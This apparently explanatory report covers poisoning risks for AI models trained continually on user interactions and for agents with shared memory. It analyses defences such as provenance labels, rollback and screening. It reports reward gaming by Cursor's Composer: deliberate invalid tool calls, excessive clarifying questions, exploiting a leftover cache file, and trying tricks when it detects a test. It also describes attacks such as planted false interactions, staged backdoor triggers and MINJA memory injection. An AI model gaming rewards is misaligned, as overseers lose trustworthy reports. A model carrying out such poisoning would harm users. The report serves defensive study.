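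The team measured the results on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margin of error or number of users. The first two measures are close to the signals that the training rewards, so they show that the training worked by that standard, but they are weak evidence about faults that users didn't notice.

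It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in December, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026). Composer 2.5, released in May, was still in service in November, according to outages.live's *Cursor* (2026). But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* does not mention real-time RL, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of Cursor's coding tool.

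Users' data still reaches new models by a slower route. Grok 4.5, released in July, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. A false interaction could affect a large model trained months later, even if Cursor had stopped updating Composer every few hours.

RLinf called Tab the first successful use of this kind of live training to improve a commercial service. Other developers, including those of the chatbot in *CharacterFlywheel*, have retrained repeatedly on conversations, but more slowly.

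### When the model games its reward

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two failures. Composer often has to call a tool, such as one that reads a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could never earn a bad reward.

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average. A broken call effectively earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

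In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

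Both failures came from Cursor's rules for turning users' behaviour into rewards, not from poisoning, because the users were honest. A poisoner can leave those rules alone and supply fake behaviour that they will reward. Cursor could correct a bad rule once for everyone, but to undo poisoning it would have to find the false data.

Poisoning defences could run into the same problem as the broken tool calls, because discarding examples changes what a model learns. If Cursor removed every suspicious-looking interaction, Composer might learn to make its failures look suspicious. A safer filter would discard examples only for reasons the model can't influence, such as who opened the account.

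Jackson and colleagues see a benefit in training on real users, who need working code and are hard to satisfy with tricks. Each attempt to cheat the reward becomes, in effect, "a bug report". This depends on the users being real and wanting working code, because a fake user can appear satisfied with anything.

The post does not discuss malicious users, and Cursor's announcements of Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 report no poisoning. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because a company has little reason to publicise an attack and might not notice a successful one.

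### A thousand false interactions

To see how exposed such a system might be, suppose one update trains Composer on a million honest interactions and 1,000 false ones from an attacker. The false ones reward Composer for choosing an unsafe setting in one software library (a package of ready-made code).

| Interactions about | Honest | False | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
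| The library, if it is popular | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The library, if it is little used | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |

Jackson and colleagues say that user feedback is noisy and that they need large batches to see any progress. Large batches also protect behaviour that most interactions affect. Suppose each honest interaction pushes some general habit, such as how long Composer's answers are, up or down by one unit at random. The pushes mostly cancel out, and the total left over is typically about the square root of their number. A million pushes would leave about 1,000 units, so an attacker's 1,000 pushes in one direction would be no larger than the usual noise.

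But for the little-used library, only 500 honest interactions matter, and they produce about 22 units of noise. The attacker's push is 45 times as large, and the attacker would still win by 500 units even if all 500 honest interactions pushed the other way.

A large batch slows the attack. If each update follows the average of the whole batch, a net push of 500 units among a million interactions moves the model only slightly. The attacker might have to repeat the attack every cycle, which would take 144,000 false interactions a month. That is a lot for one person, but far fewer than the number of exchanges Alibaba collected from Claude.

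The attacker also has to get Composer to write the unsafe code before rewarding it. As with the invented wag, that is difficult if the model almost never does so unprompted. A programmer can ask for a particular setting, but Composer might then learn to follow such requests rather than to choose the setting for people who haven't asked. How far the effect would spread is uncertain.

### Code that works until someone attacks it

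Faking a kept edit takes more effort than faking a thumbs-up, because the attacker has to run a coding session and leave the result in place. But the attacker can do this in a project nobody uses, so the code doesn't have to be good.

Honest users may help the attacker, because people usually keep code that works, and code with a security flaw often works normally until someone exploits it. If 450 of the 500 honest users kept the unsafe edit, then 1,450 of the 1,500 interactions about the library would count in its favour. Robust aggregation would make this worse by treating the 50 people who spotted the flaw as outliers.

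Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. By then the model could have gone through hundreds of updates. A company could correct the reward when someone later fixes the code, but only if it had kept a record of which interaction produced that code.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer on their own, so that people judge a finished result instead of each edit. These judgements should be more reliable, but there would be fewer of them, so each false one would carry more weight.

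They are also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. A version that learned only from one company's staff would be hard for an outsider to poison, but much easier for a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen staff account, because a few hundred false interactions could make up a large share of that company's data.

### Testing a checkpoint before release

Before release, each checkpoint must pass tests that include CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark of programming tasks. These tests should catch an update that makes the model worse in general.

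The tests would probably miss the unsafe setting. Suppose they consist of 1,000 tasks chosen at random from the kinds of work users do. The little-used library comes up in 0.05% of that work, so there is a 61% chance that no task involves it. If one does and Composer fails it, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. And Composer might well pass, since a test of whether the code works won't necessarily check whether it is secure. The planted facts in *LLM Hypnosis* likewise barely changed the model's general-knowledge score.

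Cursor would need about 6,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of including the library at least once. It could run fewer tests by choosing some of them after looking at the data. For example, if a few new accounts supplied most of the interactions about one library, Cursor could compare how the old and new checkpoints use that library and have a security tool examine the differences.

Training data can also make a test score misleading, even without an attack. Cursor accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The company could not say how large the advantage was, and removed the data for future models. A team that relied on the score to approve a release would have overestimated the model.

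A model may also behave differently in a test than it does with users. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks to get a better reward. A test built like a training environment might therefore prompt behaviour that users never see, or miss problems that they encounter.

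### Releasing slowly and going back

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users first. Jackson and colleagues describe an A/B test but not a staged rollout for each checkpoint. A staged rollout would help against failures that affect many users, though the flattering version of GPT-4o shows that trial users may like a version that is worse for them.

A little-used library has too few interactions for complaints to reveal poisoning reliably. If 5% of users tried a new checkpoint for five hours, they would account for about 25 of the 500 interactions involving that library in that time. Suppose people normally send a dissatisfied message after 10% of interactions, and the poison doubles that to 20%. Cursor would expect five complaints instead of two or three. But a healthy checkpoint would produce five or more complaints about one time in ten, so a company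 that monitored thousands of libraries this way would get hundreds of false alarms.

A longer trial would collect more evidence, but it conflicts with the reason for updating so often. If most users stay on an old checkpoint for a week, most of the new data comes from that outdated version. Cursor would have to accept less efficient training in return for more time to notice an attack.

If Cursor discovered poison later, it could restore an older checkpoint. Storage should not prevent this, since Composer 2.5's 1.04 trillion weights take up about two terabytes at two bytes each, and 144 checkpoints would need about 300 terabytes. Engineers could find the first bad checkpoint among the 144 in eight tests by testing the middle one and then repeatedly halving the range.

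This works only if Cursor has a test that reveals the poison and the model keeps the poisoned behaviour once it has learned it. Even then, the first checkpoint that fails the test may come well after the attack began. A rollback also discards what the model learned from honest interactions. Cursor could train the old checkpoint on those interactions again, but they came from later versions of the model, so they would be the kind of older, mismatched data that Jackson and colleagues wanted to avoid.

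### Poison split between training stages

Two recent studies examined how poison accumulates when a model keeps training. In one, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests if the prompt ended with a certain phrase. They tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

The models first learned from 24,500 written answers, of which 4,500 showed the model refusing a harmful request. Replacing 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, with harmful answers to prompts containing the phrase was enough to make the backdoor work over 90% of the time. The team then tuned the models on people's preferences using DPO. When this second dataset was clean, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero.

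The backdoor came back when the second dataset was poisoned too. The results below are for the smallest model.

| Refusals poisoned in the first stage | Preferences poisoned in the second stage | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

An attacker who split the poison between the stages did better than one who put it all in one stage. A company that checked each dataset separately could therefore underestimate the danger, because an amount of poison that looks harmless in one stage may build on what the model learned in another. The percentages refer to datasets of different sizes, though, so the last two rows don't represent the same number of poisoned examples.

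The stages mattered even more with PPO, a method in which a reward model scores the main model's answers. Poisoning 5% of the preferences used to train the reward model had almost no effect by itself. Combined with poison in the first stage, it produced a strong backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest one.

Two attackers who chose different trigger phrases did not help each other in this way. With DPO, each phrase had its own effect, and when a prompt contained both, the later attacker's phrase dominated. Repeated updates therefore help a single patient attacker most, or several with the same goal.

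Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training switches a backdoor off without removing it. In another test, they poisoned the first stage, ran a completely clean DPO stage, and then poisoned a third stage that used PPO, and the backdoor did not return. In the tests where it did return, clean and poisoned preferences were mixed in the same stage. Training on trusted data alone for a period may therefore do more good than mixing the same data with new poison, although a stronger attack in the third stage might have brought the backdoor back.

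These are different kinds of training, each done once, while Composer repeatedly went through the same kind of update. The experiments show that poison from one round can make later poison more effective, but not how much would build up over 144 rounds.

Coding companies can avoid some of this risk by getting rewards from sources other than users. Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, a training method that can score answers by fixed rules, because it doesn't use outsiders' preferences. This method suits code well. For Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program, asked the model to rebuild the feature, and used the program's tests to decide the reward.

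Fake users can't change whether a test passes, but the model can still cheat. In one case, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the code that the agent had deleted. In another, it reconstructed what it needed from compiled Java code. Cursor caught both with monitoring software. Tests also don't measure whether users found a solution clear or convenient, which was why the company wanted their reactions.

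### Facts that flip suddenly

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied what happens when a finished model continues training on text that repeats false claims. They used four Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion weights, and 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible false alternative. For example, the false alternative to the cheetah being the fastest animal was the tiger. The team rewrote the claims as news, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and other kinds of text.

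The training text contained nothing but these claims, so the percentage of false ones was also the attacker's local share.

| False share of the text | Questions answered with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The abstract reports an effect of over 55% when the false share is 50% or more, but the detailed results give the lower figures in the table. The attacker's two-thirds share in the library example would fall between the second and third rows. The comparison is loose because these models learned by imitating written text, while Composer learned from rewards. The models also changed their answers more readily on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, so a little-used library might be harder to poison than the attacker's share suggests.

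The models' preferences typically held steady for a long time and then flipped within a short stretch of training. When all the text was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. If Composer behaved similarly, a checkpoint could correctly answer a direct question about the poisoned subject when it was already close to flipping. If engineers restored the last checkpoint that answered correctly, they would keep most of the poison's effect, and a little more poison could flip the model again.

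A better test would measure how strongly the model prefers the true answer. Churina and colleagues subtract the log-probability of the false answer from that of the true one:

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

The result is about 3 if the true answer is 20 times as likely as the false one, and about 0.7 if it is only twice as likely. The model would give the true answer in both cases, but a fall from 3 to 0.7 over a few dozen checkpoints would be a clear warning. Cursor could track preferences between safe and unsafe code in the same way if it knew which pairs to compare.

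On general tests, the 7-billion-weight model's scores for truthfulness and human preferences mostly stayed about the same, but its score for common sense fell sharply. Continued training on clean text lowered that score only modestly, so most of the damage came from the false claims. Ordinary release tests would probably have caught this attack, but it was far cruder than hiding a few false interactions among a million honest ones.

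### Removing what a model has learned

Churina and colleagues also tried to undo the false preferences with a technique called patching. While the poisoned model processed a question, they replaced its internal state at one layer with that of a clean model. This restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in later layers, and less well when the model preferred the false answer more strongly.

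Patching is more useful for diagnosis than for repair. It changes the model's state for a single question without changing its weights. It also requires a clean copy of the model, which a company could release instead. But patching suggests where in a model to look for damage, and it suggests that the correct answer was often still recoverable.

More training on clean data is the simplest remedy, and it often weakens poison, as it did in tests by Souly and colleagues and by Graf and colleagues, but it is hard to know when to stop. After Sanderson and colleagues' clean preference training, the backdoor would have seemed gone even to an operator who tried the secret phrase, though the same training with a little poison mixed in left the backdoor fully working.

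Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the poisoning began avoids that doubt. But for a model that changes every five hours, the company has to work out when the false interactions started, which may be weeks before anyone could see their effect. It therefore needs to keep both the checkpoints and records of which accounts contributed to each update.

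## Agents whose memory is shared between users

An AI agent can also learn from its users without any change to its weights. After a task, it stores a record of what it did or a short lesson from the task. When a similar task comes up, the agent's software retrieves the closest matches and adds them to the prompt as facts or worked examples.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, shares memory between users. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a version number that has to match in three files. If Copilot detects this while reviewing one person's code, it stores the fact and the three locations. An agent that later edits one of the files for someone else can use this memory to update the other two. In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not.

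### Private and shared memory

Copilot keeps two kinds of memory. According to GitHub's documentation, facts about a repository (a project's store of code) are available to everyone who uses Copilot's memory in that repository, while a user's preferences affect only their own sessions. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also offers both kinds. The research system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) likewise shares experience between users but keeps their preferences separate.

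In group chats with agents such as Continua and ElizaOS, users share the conversation itself. ChatGPT is a less clear case. The paper on MINJA, the best-known attack on shared memory, cites ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of sharing, but that setting appears to concern training, not putting one person's memories into another's chat.

A false entry in shared memory can reach anyone whose task resembles the one that produced it, while one in private memory normally harms one person.

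### Misleading records from an ordinary user

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which the attacker can only ask questions and read the answers. One target was EHRAgent, a research system that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code. The attacker asks about patient A while suggesting that A's data is now under patient B. If the agent accepts this, it looks up B instead, and the system stores its reasoning as an example of how to answer questions about A. A doctor who later asks about A may get B's prescriptions.

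The team also tested a shopping agent and one that answers exam questions.

| Task | Model | Planting attempts that worked | Later answers that followed the planted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, one patient swapped for another | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records, one drug swapped for another | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
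| Shopping, one product swapped for another | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2% of the attempts planted a record, and 76.8% of later answers followed the false reasoning. Performance on unrelated tasks barely changed, except on the exam questions, where it fell by ten percentage points.

These results depend on conditions that favored the attacker. All users shared one memory, and the hospital and exam agents stored every interaction. The shopping agent stored only interactions that the user judged successful, but here the user was the attacker. The honest queries mixed in with the attack also did not concern the targeted patient or product, so the attacker's share of the interactions on that subject was close to 100%.

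### When honest records crowd out false ones

When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for swapped patients. It fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped drugs, and hardly changed for shopping. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so honest records about other patients can displace the planted ones.

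In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on hospital records with smaller models. The agent's memory started either empty or with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient.

| Model | Attack success, empty memory | With six honest records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.94% | 0% |

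For each new question, the agent retrieved only the three records that needed the fewest single-character changes to match it. The planted records mentioned a second patient's number, which made them a worse match than the honest ones. When the agent retrieved ten records, the attack's success rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The memory probably held only those ten records, six honest and four planted.

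Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That seems right for patients with a long history, but a new patient has no honest records, however large the memory is. They also tested only one pair of patients. A system that matched records by meaning instead of spelling might have ranked the planted records higher.

Honest records gave much less protection in Karunanidhi's *Utility Under Attack* (2026). The study used a standard memory test in which the answer to each question is in about 250 records of past conversation. Karunanidhi added three plain false statements per question, 1.2% of all the records, and accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The true answer was still in memory, but the false statements reused the wording of the question, and one of them ranked first every time. So an attacker who can guess the question doesn't need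 to outnumber the honest records.

Later attacks also target agents that store only selected information, and *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% against them. A separate benchmark, also called *MemPoison* (2026), tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories changed 55–67% of responses. Entries that arrived through other agents or tools did more damage than those from users' messages.

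### One user's instruction, everyone's rule

In a group chat, an attacker can use a direct request to affect other users, without disguising it as a past example. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MURMUR*, added the agents Continua and ElizaOS to their own Discord server. After they bypassed one of Continua's safeguards, one user's request to put a link in all reminders made the agent add it to another user's reminder.

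In simulated office, messaging and airline tasks, such attacks succeeded from 18.8% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano to 84.9% on Claude Sonnet 4. Prompt injections hidden in documents succeeded at most 3.8% of the time on the same models. Developers can train a model to distrust instructions in a document, but an agent that serves a group has to follow instructions from the group's members.

Patlan and colleagues then sorted users by task and let the agent see only the conversation about the current task. No attack crossed between groups, although an attacker could still mislead people in the same group. The agent completed 66.7% of messaging tasks instead of 81.3%, partly because the sorting sometimes cut people off from context they needed.

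Honest users can cause the same trouble. In an example from *No Attacker Needed* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), someone asks for last year's patient count and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this, and the next person, who means the calendar year, gets a wrong number with no warning. Stored conventions like this one changed 57–71% of later results. The real rate in a hospital or office is probably much lower, because the team wrote the 34 conventions by hand to cause errors in related tasks.

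### Labelling entries with their source

A memory system can record where each entry came from and prefer trusted sources when it retrieves. Karunanidhi tested this on Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. Leaving out three other terms, Aegis ranked entries by

score = 0.60 × similarity to the question + 0.15 × trust in the source

where trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted sources such as web pages. Suppose a true record has a similarity of 0.5. The planted statements gained about 0.32 by copying the question's wording, so give one a similarity of 0.82. The true record scores 0.405 and the false one 0.492, so the label makes no difference to their order.

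Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 for similarity and 0.35 for trust. The true record now scores higher, by 0.47 to 0.369. But a legitimate web page with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.405, so it ranks below any half-relevant remark by the user.

| Weight on trust | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with no attack, when the true answer came from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 85.8% |
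| 0.15 | 31.7% | not tested |
| 0.35 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

The higher weight effectively banned untrusted sources. Karunanidhi instead proposes capping the share of retrieved entries that may come from them, but has not tested this. The cap would have to be low, because the planted statements did damage when they made up only three of the fifteen retrieved entries.

Labels also need to stay attached when records are rewritten. Many agents condense old records into summaries, and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering by source afterwards fails because the summary no longer shows where its content came from. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that agents still repeated claims marked "unconfirmed". An agent whose memory stored each claim together with the person who made it stated none of six planted claims as fact, though six claims make a very small test.

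A cryptographic signature makes a label harder to forge, but *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that it proves only who wrote an entry, not whether the entry is true. A hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory would give its false entries valid signatures.

### Screening entries before storage

The filter in Aegis caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but none of Karunanidhi's 360 false statements. One of them put the user's number of Spotify playlists at 15 instead of 20. Its wording wasn't suspicious, so a filter could have caught it only by comparing the number with the correct one.

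MINJA's messages are easier to spot because they have to suggest a swap. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag them, first giving it a description of the attack on hospital records and then a general instruction to look for risks.

| Agent | Attack messages flagged, specific instruction | Attack messages flagged, general instruction | Honest messages flagged, general instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
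| Hospital, patients | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| Hospital, drugs | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam questions | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific instruction did not help against the same attack on other subjects. Like the judge in the *Phantom Transfer* tests, the model did best when someone told it what to look for.

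Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score and stored only those that scored well. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 entries it considered, including the honest ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score, so no threshold could have separated the poisoned ones from the honest ones.

Another approach is to rewrite an entry before storing it. Yang and colleagues had a model remove personal conventions, which cut contamination from 57% to 6% in a shared chat. In the two hospital databases, contamination fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%. The model cleaned the text of each record but did not change the stored code, and later agents copied the convention from the code.

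### Agreement between records

A-MemGuard, a published defence, compares the reasoning that different records lead to and flags reasoning that differs from the consensus. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this works against a few planted entries but fails when an attacker adds enough matching ones to form the consensus. It also has nothing to compare when the agent holds only one relevant record, so *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check in such cases. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) says the method doesn't apply to memories that are plain facts, because they contain no reasoning to compare.

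*SMSR* (2026) tested a simpler version, which compares the agent's answer with the one it would give without memory and uses the answer without memory if the two differ. Attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against this check and 8.0% against the paper's own method, but only the paper's method comes with a mathematical limit on an attacker's success. The test questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model could not have known. The check would therefore probably have flagged true policies too, and memory is of little use to an agent that ignores whatever it didn't already know.

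### Expiry and checks at the time of use

Copilot deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. Like the timer on a road report, this removes old information, but Dong and colleagues note that it does little against an attacker who acts shortly before the victim does. Using a memory successfully can also restart the 28 days, so a false memory that passes Copilot's checks could last indefinitely.

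Those checks matter more than the timer. Before Copilot relies on a fact about a repository, it looks up the code cited for it. GitHub planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent locations, and reports that the agents caught them in every test and stored corrections. This avoids the weakness of Karunanidhi's filter, because Copilot can compare the claim with something outside the memory. GitHub's account doesn't mention testing a more careful attack, which would cite real code that appears to support a bad habit. Copilot also creates shared facts only from the work of people with permission to change the repository. An outsider would first need an account with that permission, and anyone who has one can already add bad code directly.

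### Deleting an entry and what it leaves behind

Each memory entry is a separate item, so an operator can read it, see who created it and remove it from future searches. A training example is harder to remove because its influence is spread over weights that every other example has also changed. Copilot lets repository owners review and delete shared facts. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records who wrote each entry, how it arrived and every later change, so an operator who finds one false entry can isolate everything from the same writer.

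To find that first entry, the operator needs to know what the agent read before it went wrong. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) ran a MINJA-style attack on GPT-4.1 in two set-ups. In one, the log showed the agent reading the poisoned record in all 80 successful attacks. In the other, where the record reached the agent without a visible read, the log showed it in none of 141. Recording every entry that goes into a prompt would make the poisoned record appear in the log in both set-ups.

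Summaries and skills derived from a memory entry can remain after the entry is deleted. *MemLineage* (2026) addresses this by recording which entries each new entry was derived from, so anything derived from an untrusted source stays marked as untrusted however often the agent rewrites it. This blocked every attack in the paper's tests. An operator could also use these records to delete everything derived from a bad entry along with the entry itself, though a summary of 50 honest records and one false one would need to be rewritten instead.

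The record of where each memory came from covers only the memory system. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), poisoned content can also spread through shared files and messages between agents. A Copilot agent that followed a false convention may already have written code that uses it. If the owner deletes the memory but leaves the code, another agent could learn the convention again from that code, this time with a valid citation.

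Deletion also comes too late if a developer has already trained a model on records of the agent's work, because the poison is then in the model's weights.
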